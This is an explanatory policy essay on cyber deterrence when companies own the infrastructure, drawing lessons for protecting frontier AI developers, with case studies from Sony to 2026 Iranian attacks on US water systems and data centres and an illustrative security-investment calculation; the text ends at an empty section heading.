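# Cyber deterrence with privately owned infrastructure as a precedent for AI

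## What deterrence is, and what changes when companies own the networks

Deterrence means dissuading someone from an action by making them believe they will lose more than they gain. The practice is old, but most of the theory dates from the Cold War and concerns nuclear weapons, which states built, guarded and aimed at one another. When strategists later tried to apply the theory to attacks on computer networks, they had to account for companies owning most of those networks. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, presents a similar difficulty because private developers train and run the models. Cyber deterrence is therefore an obvious precedent for protecting AI from foreign attack, but how good a precedent it is depends on how private ownership changed deterrence.

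### Punishment, denial and credibility

A defender can deter an attack by threatening to punish the attacker afterwards (deterrence by punishment) or by making the attack unlikely to achieve its aim (deterrence by denial). A government uses punishment when it promises sanctions against the culprits, and a bank uses denial when it keeps offline copies of records that attackers might try to erase. In *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace*, the political scientist Joseph Nye (2017) explains that the word "deterrence" came to suggest punishment alone because nobody could mount an effective defence against nuclear attack. Early writers on cyber deterrence returned to denial because a defender who cannot identify the attacker has nobody to punish.

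A threat deters only if the adversary believes it, and that belief depends on capability, resolve and communication. Chemical weapons in the Second World War illustrate capability. According to Nye, the prospect of retaliation kept Hitler from using them against Britain or the United States, whereas Japan used them against Chinese soldiers and civilians. In Cold War Europe, people questioned American resolve, asking whether the United States would risk the destruction of New York to defend Berlin. American troops in Berlin helped make that commitment credible, because the Soviet Union could not seize the city without killing Americans.

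Communication is harder to judge from outside. In September 2016 President Obama reportedly warned Vladimir Putin against interfering in the American election, and eight days before the vote the United States reportedly sent Russia another warning over a hotline. Russian hacking seemed to slow. The administration considered this a success for deterrence, but critics answered that the Russians had already got most of what they wanted. The facts fit both explanations, and much of the evidence on cyber deterrence is ambiguous in the same way.

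The Berlin case is also the part of nuclear strategy closest to protecting a company. It is an example of extended deterrence, in which one state threatens retaliation on behalf of somebody else. Nye compares it with cyber deterrence. The comparison is imperfect for companies, because they normally lack the treaties and foreign garrisons that an allied government can agree to. An adversary has to guess how much risk a government would run for a film studio or a software firm.

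### Entanglement and norms

Nye broadens the classical definition of deterrence with two more mechanisms. One is entanglement, which restrains an attacker whose own interests would suffer if the attack succeeded. In 2009 the Chinese military urged its government to sell dollar holdings to punish the United States for arms sales to Taiwan. China's central bank pointed out how much China would lose, and the government sided with the bank. By the same reasoning, a Chinese attack that crippled the American power grid would damage an economy China depends on.

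Norms restrain attackers who fear for their reputation. Cyber weapons are harder to ban than chemical ones, because a single line of code may separate a weapon from a harmless program and no inspector could verify that a stockpile is gone. Nye therefore thinks a taboo on attacking certain targets, such as civilian infrastructure in peacetime, is more promising than a ban on certain weapons.

The four mechanisms differ in whom they restrain and in how much they depend on attribution, which means determining, and sometimes announcing, who carried out an attack.

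| Mechanism | Does it need attribution? | Whom it restrains, according to Nye |
|---|---|---|
| Punishment | Yes | States and criminals, though slow or doubtful attribution blunts it |
| Denial | No | Criminals and small states; a major intelligence agency will probably get through in time |
| Entanglement | No | Major states such as China; North Korea much less |
| Norms | To some degree | Major states; rogue states less; some non-state actors |

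Punishment and norms worked together in Nye's best example of progress. The United States indicted five Chinese military officers in May 2014 for stealing intellectual property from companies, and in the summer of 2015 it raised the possibility of sanctions. That September, Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support such theft for economic advantage. China had previously rejected the distinction between commercial espionage and ordinary spying. When Nye wrote, it was still disputed whether the theft had fallen as much as the declared policy had changed.

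This definition of deterrence is so broad that almost any quiet period can pass for a success, since fear, futility, self-interest and reputation all count. Nye concedes that attributing causation in particular cases is always difficult. Richard Harknett and Nye continued the argument in *Is Deterrence Possible in Cyberspace?* (2017). *Preparing the next phase of US cyber strategy* (Jun 2022) summarises the rival view, which Harknett developed with Michael Fischerkeller, that deterrence is not a credible strategy for cyberspace and that the United States should contest its adversaries continuously, an approach known as persistent engagement.

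### One owner, or many

In the nuclear case, a single state owns the weapons and the sensors that would warn of an attack, and it decides whether to respond. Contractors may build the hardware, but they do not command it. Iskander Rehman, in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, observes that deterrence theory matured slowly while unitary states kept tight control over arsenals that others could physically measure. An attack would also have few possible suspects. Nye counts nine nuclear-armed states, whose materials have fairly well-known isotopic signatures.

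Cyber attacks split these roles between companies and the government. A company usually owns the machines the attacker enters. Its staff hold the logs of the intrusion, and they or their suppliers rebuild the systems afterwards. The government still controls the diplomats, prosecutors, spies and armed forces.

Stuxnet, malware that many observers attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed more than 1,000 Iranian centrifuges. Afterwards, in 2012 and 2013, attackers flooded American financial institutions with traffic and disrupted their services. Nye reports that some analysts believe Iran did this in retaliation. If they are right, the banks were attacked over an operation in which they had no part. A nuclear strategist would recognise the pattern of attack and retaliation, but would have expected the government to know that it was choosing a risk for itself, whereas here its choice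 also put private banks at risk.

Evidence is similarly divided between governments and companies. After North Korea damaged machines and data at Sony Pictures in 2014, the US government publicly blamed it but at first avoided fully disclosing how it knew. Technical experts outside government were openly sceptical. Their doubts eased after a press leak suggested that American intelligence had access to North Korean networks, which exposed a sensitive source. Private security companies can reduce a government's need to expose its sources by publishing their own findings.

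Repair changes cyber strategy in a way that has no close nuclear counterpart. Nye argues that a state hit first can patch the damage, much as ground crews fill craters in a bombed runway, and so need not lose its chance to respond. This is his reply to analysts, who often fear that cyber weapons reward whoever strikes first. Patching can also punish the attacker, because a victim who publishes the attacker's code lets everyone close the hole it exploited, which may ruin an expensive weapon even if no one knows who built it.

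Jun adds that defending a grid can weaken deterrence. Suppose the United States and China each refrain from attacking the other's power grid because each could hit back. If the United States clears every Chinese foothold out of its own grid during a crisis, it may consider the work purely defensive, but China would see that the United States no longer has a reason for restraint. When a grid is privately owned, employees of utilities and software suppliers do some of that clearing, and they could alter the balance between the two governments during routine maintenance.

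### The 85% figure

American officials often argue for partnership with business by saying that the private sector owns 85% of the nation's critical infrastructure, though that number is poorly sourced. Critical infrastructure means the systems that a government has formally designated as essential.

In *Is It Really 85 Percent?* (2021), Paul Rosenzweig, a former Homeland Security official, looked for the origin of the 85 percent figure. He did not find it in the 1997 report of the presidential commission that began modern American work on critical infrastructure protection, and a colleague told him that it was also absent from a presidential report of January 2001. The earliest appearance he could identify is in the Bush administration's *National Strategy for Homeland Security* (2002), which describes the private sector as "owner of 85 percent of our infrastructure" and cites no source.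 The strategy applies the number to American infrastructure in general, both in that sentence and in its passage on protecting critical infrastructure. Elsewhere it says that the private sector owns "the vast majority" of critical infrastructure.

Later sources soon added the missing word, "critical". The Heritage Foundation's *Securing America's Critical Infrastructures* applied the 85% to "critical infrastructures and key assets", and a later White House strategy on information sharing gave it as an estimate for infrastructure critical to physical and economic security. After that the citations became circular. Rosenzweig traced the number from a 2011 report by the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to a 2009 report by the Government Accountability Office, which had taken it from the Department of Homeland Security, FEMA's parent department. The Center for American Progress, in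 *New Strategies to Protect America*, put the share at 90%. In *Is 85% of US Critical Infrastructure in Private Hands?*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2021) said he had never found a factual basis for the claim either, although he thought it safe to call the private share "a lot".

Three students at George Washington University, whom Rosenzweig advised, then examined water, non-nuclear energy and food. Their results depend heavily on what one counts. *Turns Out It Is Not 85 Percent* (Rosenzweig 2022) reports that private owners hold 77% of the utilities in Florida, but the public 23% serve 92% of the population. In *And What It Means For Government Action / Inaction*, the consultant Dale Peterson reviewed the students' state tables for water and found that public bodies serve over 85% of Americans, nearly the reverse of the slogan. In energy, by contrast, the federal cybersecurity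 agency puts the private share at more than 80%, in a passage that the National Security Archive's *Critical Infrastructure* page reproduces.

So it is safe to say that companies own much of the infrastructure, but not that they own 85% of it. The difference matters because people have based policy on the number. As early as 2005, *Potholes and Detours in the Road to Critical Infrastructure Protection Policy* disputed the argument that government is helpless because private firms own most of the systems. Ownership also doesn't determine how secure a system is. Peterson notes that the mostly public water sector generally lags behind the large private electricity, oil and gas companies in protecting its industrial controls.

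### What an AI developer holds

An AI developer, a company that trains frontier models, holds assets of three quite different kinds.

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Training adjusts them over weeks or months of computation until the model performs well. The weights are stored as files, and a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized external drive. A thief who copies the files can run the model without repeating the training, and the owner may not notice the theft because the original files are still there.

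Computing power means specialised chips, the data centres that house them, and the electricity and cooling that keep them running. It is physical, so an attacker can destroy it or cut its power, but the owner can replace it given money and time. The owner may not be the AI developer, since many developers rent capacity from cloud companies. Anyone who steals a model's weights also needs computing power to run them. The American Security Project, in *Securing the Stack* (2026), calls continuity of compute a national security priority, as American government and defence bodies rapidly embed AI systems that carry out tasks without human oversight. ARI (2026), a US policy group, argues for treating AI infrastructure as its own critical infrastructure sector.

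An AI agent is a system that plans and takes actions with software tools over many steps. The developer or a customer gives the model a goal. The model produces an instruction, such as to open a file or run a program. Ordinary software carries it out and returns the result, and the model then chooses the next step. An agent's reach depends on the accounts and permissions people have given it and on how well the surrounding software confines it. A company can run many copies of an agent at once. Unlike a file of weights or a rack of chips, an agent can take actions that affect third parties.

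Rehman points out that because private companies lead AI development, vital infrastructure and talent sit outside secure government facilities and are more exposed to espionage and sabotage. Banks and power companies were exposed in the same way, which is why the cyber record is worth consulting.

### When a cyber lesson carries over

A lesson from cyber deterrence carries over to AI only if four conditions hold:

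1. The attack hits the same party as in the cyber case.
2. The same party can see the attack.
3. Someone can repair the damage.
4. The same party controls the means of reply.

If a policy fails the test, its record in cyberspace is not evidence that it would be useful for AI. The policy could still be useful, but its supporters have to make the case on other grounds.

It matters who is attacked because the victim has the motive to spend money on defence and call for help. In the usual cyber case, the victim is a company. But if a company's own AI agent breaks into somebody else's network, the company is the source of the attack, and policies designed for corporate victims wrongly assume it is the target. Detection matters too, because nobody can respond to an intrusion that nobody has noticed. A bank whose servers are flooded with traffic knows within minutes, but a developer may not know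 that someone has copied its model weights.

The condition on repair matters because much of the patience in cyber strategy, including the willingness to absorb an attack and respond later by other means, depends on the assumption that the victim will recover. A data centre can be rebuilt, though this takes far longer than restoring a server from backup. But the theft of model weights can't be undone, because no patch removes a copy from someone else's machine.

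Governments have mostly controlled the response to cyberattacks, even when companies supplied evidence and made repairs. Governments will still control sanctions, indictments and military force when the target is an AI developer. But they may not keep control of offensive cyber tools if the most capable ones come to depend on models that a company owns and can refuse to supply.

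## When an attack on a company is treated as an attack on the nation

A government that controls the means of responding still has to decide whether an attack on a company calls for a response. Foreign criminals defraud and extort companies every day without prompting a diplomatic response. International law grades hostile acts between states by severity, but governments have seldom invoked the most serious categories when the victims were companies, and they have mostly decided on political grounds.

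### Intervention, force and armed attack

Three legal categories matter here, from least to most serious. The first is unlawful intervention, which means coercing another state over something it is entitled to decide for itself, such as its elections. The second is the use of force, which Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter prohibits. The third is an armed attack, which is force grave enough to give the victim state a right of self-defence under Article 51. In its 1986 judgment on American support for the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice held that "scale and effects" separate an armed attack from a mere frontier incident.

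The legal category of an attack determines how a state may respond. A state can always take unfriendly but legal measures, such as expelling diplomats. It can also answer an unlawful intervention with countermeasures, which are acts short of force that would normally break its obligations to the offender. Most governments read the law as permitting force only in response to an armed attack. The United States has long held that any illegal use of force can justify self-defence, so it and its allies could classify the same incident differently.

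The most cited attempt by lawyers to apply this to malware is the non-binding *Tallinn Manual*. A group of experts wrote it at the invitation of NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia and published it in 2013, with a second edition in 2017. Under the manual, a cyber operation is a use of force if its scale and effects are comparable to those of a conventional operation that would count as one. Malware that opens a dam's floodgates is therefore treated like a bomb that breaches the dam. For harder cases, the manual lists eight factors that states are likely to weigh, including how severe, direct and measurable the harm is, and how far a state or its military took part.

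The experts agreed that the Stuxnet attack on Iran was a use of force, but they disagreed about whether it was an armed attack. They also disagreed about whether an operation that crashed a major stock exchange without physical damage would be one. France said in 2019 that an operation with no physical effects could still be a use of force. Most attacks on companies fall into this disputed area because they destroy data and revenue but cause no physical damage.

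Under the manual, a sufficiently grave attack on property inside a state's territory is an attack on that state, whoever owns the property. The experts found no clear rule for private property abroad, but suggested weighing the extent of the damage, whether the property was governmental or private, and whether the motive was political. These rules concern the conduct of states, so they are hard to apply to criminals who act on their own.

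NATO bases its policy on the same test and has kept it vague. At their 2014 summit in Wales, the allies declared that a cyberattack could lead them to invoke Article 5, the alliance's collective defence clause, and that they would decide case by case. In Brussels in 2021 they added that the cumulative impact of significant malicious cyber activities might in certain circumstances amount to an armed attack, but they did not say how they would add up the impact of separate incidents. The addition matters for companies because an adversary may rob or disrupt hundreds of them without any single incident being grave enough to count as an armed attack.

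### What critical infrastructure designation promises

American law defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets whose "incapacity or destruction" would have a debilitating impact on security, the economy or public health. The government recognises 16 sectors, each with a lead federal agency and councils where owners and officials plan together. Owners can expect warnings and technical help, but designation does not commit the government to defend them, retaliate on their behalf or cover their losses.

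Designating a sector as critical infrastructure also does not usually oblige owners to secure their systems. Water has long been a designated sector. In March 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told states to include cybersecurity in their routine inspections of water systems. Three states and two industry associations sued, a court suspended the instruction, and the agency withdrew it that October. The government needed a separate legal power to impose the requirement, because designation did not provide one.

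Designation as critical infrastructure matters somewhat more in diplomacy. In 2015 a United Nations group of governmental experts, including Americans, Russians and Chinese, agreed on a voluntary norm that states should not knowingly damage one another's critical infrastructure. Each government decides what counts as critical, and the American definition is broad. Its commercial facilities sector includes film studios, so Sony Pictures was arguably critical infrastructure when North Korea attacked it, though this had little effect on the response.

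### Five attacks and the replies to them

The cases below differ in victim, harm and attacker. Albania is there for contrast, because the main victim was a government.

| Attack | Victim | Harm | Official words | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran on US banks, 2011–2013 | 46 companies, mostly financial | Websites repeatedly unavailable; tens of millions of dollars in costs | Little public blame at the time | Appeal to other countries to block the traffic; charges against seven Iranians in 2016 |
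| Sony Pictures, 2014 | A film studio | Wiped computers, leaked files, threats to cinemas | "Cyber-vandalism", not war | Public blame within four weeks; sanctions on North Korea two weeks later |
| NotPetya, 2017 | Ukraine, then companies worldwide | Over $10 billion, on a White House estimate | "Reckless and indiscriminate" | Public blame after almost eight months; sanctions and later charges |
| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | A fuel pipeline company | Main East Coast fuel line shut for days | A criminal act by hackers based in Russia | Emergency transport rules, recovery of part of the ransom, new security orders, a warning to Putin |
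| Albania, 2022 | Government networks | Public services offline, data destroyed | "State aggression" by Iran | Albania broke off diplomatic relations |

None of these governments declared that it had suffered an armed attack. Albania came closest. Its prime minister, Edi Rama, later said he had considered asking NATO to invoke Article 5 but decided against it.

The size of the financial losses is a poor guide to how governments responded. NotPetya, which Russian military intelligence spread through an update to Ukrainian accounting software, cost far more than the other four attacks, yet Western governments took almost eight months to blame Russia for it. Sony put its investigation and repair costs at roughly $35 million for the financial year, a small sum for a national crisis. President Obama nevertheless took up the case within weeks, because the hackers had threatened cinemas over a comedy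 about North Korea's leader and the studio had cancelled the release, which allowed him to present the attack as foreign censorship of Americans.

The government acted fastest when an attack had physical effects. The criminals who attacked Colonial had encrypted business systems, and the company itself shut the pipeline as a precaution, but petrol stations still ran out of fuel. The administration relaxed fuel transport rules within days. Six weeks after the attack, President Biden gave Vladimir Putin a list of the 16 critical sectors and told him they were off limits.

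An existing conflict has made one government readier to treat a cyberattack as the act of another state, and another government more cautious in its response. Albania shelters an Iranian opposition group, which gave Iran a motive and made it easy for Rama to recognise the attack as one government striking at another. When the banks were attacked, the Obama administration was already sanctioning Iran over its nuclear programme. According to *The Washington Post*, officials considered hacking the source of the traffic but instead asked 120 countries to help cut it off, partly because they feared escalation.

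Visibility and symbolism fit the record better than cost does. But five well-known cases are not enough to separate their effects from those of the attacker's power or the quality of the evidence, which was unusually good in the Sony case. A leader may find it easier to punish North Korea than Russia, regardless of the damage.

### The water attacks of July 2026

American water systems then provided a test during a war. The United States and Israel began bombing Iran at the end of February 2026. Between 26 and 28 July, several Minnesota towns reported failures at their water plants, according to NPR's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*. In Braham, a town of about 1,700 people, a treatment pump stopped. The city drew on a storage tank and asked residents to save water, and workers restored the flow within a couple of hours by running the pump manually. The most serious incident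 was in Georgia, where a pumping station failed in Clayton County, near Atlanta, and officials briefly told residents to boil their water. The county's utility serves 300,000 people, according to Al Habtoor Research Centre's *Iran's Water Signal*.

The attackers had reached programmable logic controllers, the small industrial computers that operate pumps and valves. Many of these controllers were connected directly to the internet through a cellular modem. The federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), quoted in CPO Magazine's *CISA*, observed hostile activity against more than 100 exposed water systems that month. Fewer incidents have been publicly identified. Musheno (2026) compiled them from press reports and expert analysis in *Mapping Iranian Cyberattacks on U.S. Water Systems*. His findings, as tabulated in Small Wars Journal's *Mapping Iran's Cyberattack on American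 Water Infrastructure* (2026), add up to 55 attacks in nine states, 36 of them in Minnesota. He graded only the Georgia attack as high as "medium". The FBI at first confirmed seven affected states, and by 6 August CBS News' *America's water systems are getting hacked amid security gaps* put the number at a dozen or more.

Iran was suspected immediately, but President Donald Trump rejected that explanation. On 31 July he blamed Minnesota and its Democratic governor, Tim Walz, according to CBS News' *Trump blames "grossly incompetent" Minnesota for cyberattacks, despite feds investigating Iran's role*. Federal investigators were still examining whether Iran was involved and whether someone else had posed as Iran to escalate the war. Minnesota officials had already received briefings that Iran was probably responsible, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Trump blames 'incompetent' Minnesota,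 not Iran, for water system cyberattacks*. Walz replied that Trump knew who had done it, and that federal cuts to CISA had left the country vulnerable.

More evidence emerged in August, but it did not settle the official position. A photo caption in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Water systems are ripe for cyberattacks, experts warn after suspected Iranian hacks* (2026) stated that US intelligence agencies blamed Iran's Revolutionary Guards for the Minnesota campaign. CyberAv3ngers, a group linked to the Guards, claimed responsibility and said it had meant "only to warn". That claim is weak evidence alone, since Iranian groups often exaggerate their exploits. When Combs asked about Iran's role in September, an FBI spokesman declined to discuss it (*FBI working with private sector and US allies*, 2026).

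In written testimony to Congress in November, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin came closer to blaming Iran for the July attacks but did not do so. He said that Iranian government hackers and pro-Iranian criminals had targeted American networks since the war began, increasingly in sectors that included water, according to Hindustan Times' *Iran-linked cyberattacks have targeted US energy, water and financial systems*. France publicly blamed the Revolutionary Guards after hackers overheated refrigerators in supermarkets, according to NDTV's *Iran Dials Up Cyber Attack Pressure, Targets Supermarkets, Water Systems*.

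The United States did punish Iranian hackers that August, though on other grounds. Prosecutors charged 17 Iranians on 18 August over intrusions at universities, companies and government agencies (ABC News, *17 Iranians charged in US cyber theft campaign, federal prosecutors say*, 2026). Six days later the Treasury sanctioned members of a hacking group inside Iran's intelligence ministry, which is separate from the Revolutionary Guards. Greig (2026), in *US sanctions Iranian cyber actors as UK discloses power plant attack*, describes those sanctions as part of a package meant to help reopen the Strait of Hormuz. The Treasury cited intrusions going back to 2023, so the sanctions can hardly be counted as a reply to the water attacks. In CSIS's *The Cyberattacks on the U.S Water Sector and the Iran Question*, Nikita Shah expected covert American cyber operations in response, but nobody outside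 government can confirm whether any took place.

The legal thresholds for using force had little bearing here. A statement of the American position, reproduced in Jewish Virtual Library's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law*, says the United States was already in an armed conflict with Iran and acting in self-defence. On that view, it didn't need a new armed attack to justify force. The law on how wars are fought still applied, and GZERO Media's *Iran turns water into a weapon* points out that it prohibits attacks on infrastructure that civilians need to survive. Lawyers could argue over whether a few hours of low water pressure is serious enough to break that rule.

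Shah thinks Trump may have deliberately denied Iran's role so that the attacks couldn't be called an escalation and negotiations could continue. She agrees that they weren't an escalation, since the hackers exploited default passwords and other basic weaknesses as they found them. Small Wars Journal offers two explanations for the modest damage. Iran may have held back to send a warning, or it may have done roughly as much as it could. Only in the first case was Iran deterred from doing worse.

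Many of the victims were town and county utilities, but their position was much like that of a private company. They owned the machines, noticed the failure and restored the service, but had no means of striking back. Businesses and towns alike lack the power to respond because the federal government controls it. Public ownership also gave the president someone at home to blame, because the utilities belonged to a state whose governor was a political opponent. A president could similarly blame a company in political disfavour.

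Support has mainly been help with defence. *Water utilities in 26 states have signed up for cyber help* (Teale, 2026) reports that a Water Watch Center opened in August and that utilities in 26 states had signed up by late November. The country has about 152,000 public water systems, so most still lack this help.

### Who pays

Labelling an attack an act of war can leave the company that suffered it without insurance cover, because insurers commonly exclude war damage. NotPetya disabled some 40,000 computers at the drug maker Merck, which put its losses at $1.4 billion and claimed on its property insurance. Several insurers refused to pay, citing a clause that excluded "hostile or warlike action" by a government. They argued that Russia had launched NotPetya against Ukraine.

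Merck won in a New Jersey court in 2021 and again on appeal in 2023. The appeal judges held that the exclusion applied only if military action was involved in some way, and that an attack that spread from an accounting software supplier to a drug company did not qualify. The remaining insurers settled in January 2024, before the state's supreme court ruled.

Insurers had already begun rewriting their policies. From March 2023, Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, required its members' standalone cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that significantly impair a country's ability to function. Under some of the model clauses written for the market, the first test of whether an attack was state-backed is whether the victim's own government has blamed another state. If the damage is severe enough, a public accusation meant to deter the attacker could therefore leave the victim without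 cover, which gives the company a reason to hope that its government stays quiet.

In 2025 the British government took on part of the financial risk from a cyberattack on a private company. The attack stopped production at Jaguar Land Rover for about five weeks from the start of September, and small suppliers began running out of money. Ministers announced a guarantee for a £1.5 billion commercial loan, so taxpayers would bear much of the lender's loss if the carmaker failed to repay. They did this to protect jobs in the supply chain, even though they had not accused any state of the attack and carmaking was not on Britain's list of critical infrastructure. The guarantee kept suppliers in business, but it did nothing to discourage the attackers, and other large companies may conclude that they can spend less on insurance.

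### Should AI be critical infrastructure?

The case for designating AI rests on how many other services now use it. ARI's *The Invisible Backbone* asks the president to create an AI sector covering model developers, data centres, chip makers and the companies that deliver AI services. It applies a test that CISA devised for proposed new sectors:

1. The sector's assets must provide a common function.
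2. Their disruption must be debilitating.
3. Existing arrangements must be inadequate for managing the risks.
4. Designation must bring useful coordination.

On the second point, ARI cites a 2024 survey in which 64% of federal employees reported using AI at least several times a week. But frequent use is weak evidence of dependence, since an office can lose a convenient tool and still do its work. ARI's better argument is that a handful of companies build the models that everyone else's products rely on, so a flaw in one model can spread through many sectors at once, and no single customer can fix it.

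Opponents can answer that the information technology and communications sectors already cover many of the same companies, and that a seventeenth sector would add meetings without improving security. The water sector's experience supports this objection, because many of its controllers were still exposed to the open internet with default passwords after it was designated. ARI partly concedes the point by asking Congress separately for power to set security baselines. Britain made data centres critical national infrastructure in September 2024, but it likewise needed a later bill to impose duties on their operators.

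The statutory definition also fits some AI assets badly. It is based on the effects of a system being incapacitated or destroyed. That suits a data centre, but a thief who copies model weights leaves the original working. Designation might bring the developer advice on preventing theft, though the harm would not be the kind the law describes. Designating the AI sector would also leave out things it depends on, such as water. Jake Braun, a former White House cyber official, told NPR that one purpose of the July attacks was to show that Iran could cut off the water to American data centres.

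On balance, designation seems worthwhile as a way to organise cooperation, provided nobody mistakes it for protection. The government would have to use other means to create security duties and a credible threat of response.

### The drone strikes on Amazon's data centres

On 1 March 2026, in the first days of the war, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another landed close enough to a third, in Bahrain, to damage it. Amazon did not say whose drones they were, as NDTV's *Drone Strikes On Middle East Data Centres Signal Pivot In Next-Gen Warfare* noted, but AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry's vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) identified them as Iranian. The company reported structural damage, loss of power, and water damage from putting out fires.

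Amazon groups its data centres into zones that are meant to take over each other's work if one fails. *Iranian drone strikes on Amazon data centers highlight tech's exposure* (Halverson) reports that two of the three zones in the Emirates were badly impaired and the third strained under the extra traffic. Disruption stayed fairly local at first, and Amazon advised customers to move their work to other regions. But repair has been slow. In mid-September, Hindustan Times' *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) described the sites in both countries as still offline, and *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data* (Tangermann, 2026) reported that some customers' data was permanently lost.

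These were general cloud sites, so the episode is evidence about computing power but not much about frontier models. It does show that cyber strategy's assumption of a quick recovery can fail. Braham had its water back in hours because a worker could run a pump manually, but a wrecked data centre has no manual fallback.

Physical destruction also settles whether the harm was serious enough to count as force, but not which nation Iran attacked. Amazon is American, but the buildings were in the Emirates and Bahrain, which have the clearer legal claim to have suffered an armed attack. The United States would have to rely on the uncertain rule about private property abroad. It was already bombing Iran, so any response on Amazon's behalf would be hard to distinguish from the rest of the campaign. Most of the publicly reported response came from Amazon, which repaired what it could and worked with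 local authorities.

A data centre can also lose its protection as a civilian object. The law of war permits attacks on property that makes an effective contribution to military action, if destroying it offers a definite military advantage. According to ARI, American forces have used AI tools for real-time targeting in the operations in Iran. If armed forces run such work in commercial data centres, an enemy can argue that those buildings are legitimate targets. Governments that want a taboo against striking AI infrastructure would therefore have to separate military work from civilian work, at some expense, or accept a weak taboo.

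### Ambiguity or a declared line

NATO's case-by-case formula leaves an adversary unsure how far it can go. It also lets the allies avoid carrying out a threat that turns out to be unwise. With a declared line, the adversary knows what to avoid and the defender has staked its reputation on responding, but everything short of the line may look permitted.

Biden's list of 16 sectors was the boldest attempt to draw a red line for privately owned systems. It was too broad to be credible, since it covered a large part of the economy and the United States was unlikely to confront Russia over every ransomware case. Within three weeks of the Geneva summit, a gang that American officials linked to Russia attacked the software company Kaseya and, through it, up to 1,500 businesses. Biden had addressed his warning to Russia, so Iran could not have defied it in 2026. Still, the list included water, and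 a foreign government that saw Washington decline to name a culprit in July would have learned to discount such lists.

Ambiguity also has drawbacks, and much of the burden falls on companies. A developer that doesn't know what the government will treat as its own concern can't judge how much protection to buy, or whether a data centre abroad has the same backing as one in Virginia. An adversary may also interpret vagueness as reluctance to respond, and the five cases above would encourage that interpretation.

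For AI, a government would do better to declare which consequences it won't tolerate than to list protected companies. It could plausibly draw the line at deaths or the prolonged loss of an essential service, whatever the target, and leave its choice of response open. This would cover the destruction of a data centre that hospitals rely on, but not the theft of model weights, which may cause no visible harm for months. A government that wanted to deter such theft would need to declare that separately and be able to detect the theft.

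## Dividing the work between company defences and state punishment

Declaring some attacks off limits achieves little unless someone can block or punish them. The Stimson Center (2025), a Washington think tank, points out that companies do most of the blocking, known as denial, but only governments can impose legal and economic sanctions. Weak defences make attacks more profitable, so a government has to threaten heavier punishment to deter them. In turn, a company that trusts its government's threats to deter attackers has less reason to spend on defence.

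### Why companies spend too little on defence

A company setting its security budget weighs the spending against the losses it expects to suffer itself, and has little commercial reason to count anyone else's. Colonial Pipeline paid a ransom and lost revenue in 2021, but the drivers who found petrol stations empty bore their own losses. Economists call these uncounted losses externalities, and they are the main reason to expect private owners to invest too little in denial.

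Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, worked out how much a company should spend on security to limit its own losses. Their model has three inputs: the loss from a breach, the chance that someone attempts one, and the chance that an attempt succeeds if the company spends nothing more on security. Spending lowers the chance of success, but each further dollar lowers it by less than the one before. The company should stop when the last dollar reduces its expected loss by one dollar.

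For two broad families of curves relating security spending to risk, the best budget is never more than about 37% of the loss the company would expect without extra spending, and it is often much less. In one family, the company should spend nothing on its most vulnerable information because spending would reduce the risk too little. Gordon and Loeb give the example of a firm trying to sell one of its businesses, where so many people know of the plan that protecting the secret may cost more than the protection is worth.

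So a company that leaves a known weakness alone may be making a sensible financial decision for itself. The 37% figure depends on the curves and on the assumption that new security measures have no fixed costs, so it is not a general law. Gordon and Loeb also exclude national assets and catastrophic losses, partly because people facing a catastrophe will pay more than the expected loss to avoid it.

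### A worked example

The numbers below are illustrative. They use one of Gordon and Loeb's curves, with values chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. Suppose an attempt is certain, and a company that spends z million dollars on security reduces the attacker's chance of success to

p = 0.5 / (0.2z + 1)

With no extra spending, half of all attempts succeed. If the company can lose $90 million, its expected cost in millions of dollars is 90p + z, where p is the chance that an attempt succeeds and z is the extra spending. This cost is lowest when (0.2z + 1)² = 9, so the company spends an extra $10 million, which lowers the chance of success to 0.167.

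Suppose the breach would cost society $1,000 million, including the company's own $90 million. The same calculation gives (0.2z + 1)² = 100, so the best budget for society is $45 million, which lowers the chance of success to 0.05. The company won't choose this budget voluntarily, because its expected cost would be $49.5 million, compared with $45 million if it did nothing.

For the attacker, let B be the gain from a successful attack and C the cost of an attempt, so an attempt is worth pB − C on average. If the government identifies and punishes the attacker with probability q, and the penalty is S, an attempt is not worthwhile when qS is greater than pB − C. The last row of the table uses B = $100 million, C = $2 million and q = 0.1.

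| Illustrative figures | No extra spending | Company's choice | Society's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security spending | $0 | $10m | $45m |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.05 |
| Expected cost to the company | $45m | $25m | $49.5m |
| Expected cost to society | $500m | $177m | $95m |
| Penalty needed to deter | $480m | $147m | $30m |

Better defences cut the penalty needed for deterrence from about $147 million to $30 million. Smaller penalties are easier for governments to impose and more believable to attackers. Better attribution also lowers the penalty needed. If the government could catch three attackers in ten instead of one in ten, $49 million would be enough, even with the defences the company would choose on its own.

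Denial alone could deter this attacker, but only by cutting the chance of success to 0.02, which would cost $120 million. Combining denial with punishment is cheaper, provided the attacker's gain is fairly modest. A foreign intelligence service may value what it steals far more highly. If its gain, B, were $1,000 million, the penalty needed to deter it would be $480 million even with the defences society prefers.

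AI may change both the productivity of security spending and the cost of attacks. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* (2026) describes frontier models that find previously unknown software flaws, which helps whoever acts first. If security spending became twice as productive (0.4z in place of 0.2z), the company would spend only about $8 million and still reduce an attack's chance of success to 0.12. But if the cost of an attack (C) fell to zero, the necessary penalty would rise by $20 million whatever the defences, a large increase on $30 million. CSIS reports that the strongest results for AI-assisted defence still come from controlled or pilot settings, and warns that attackers could move faster than defenders during the transition.

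### One company's security depends on another's

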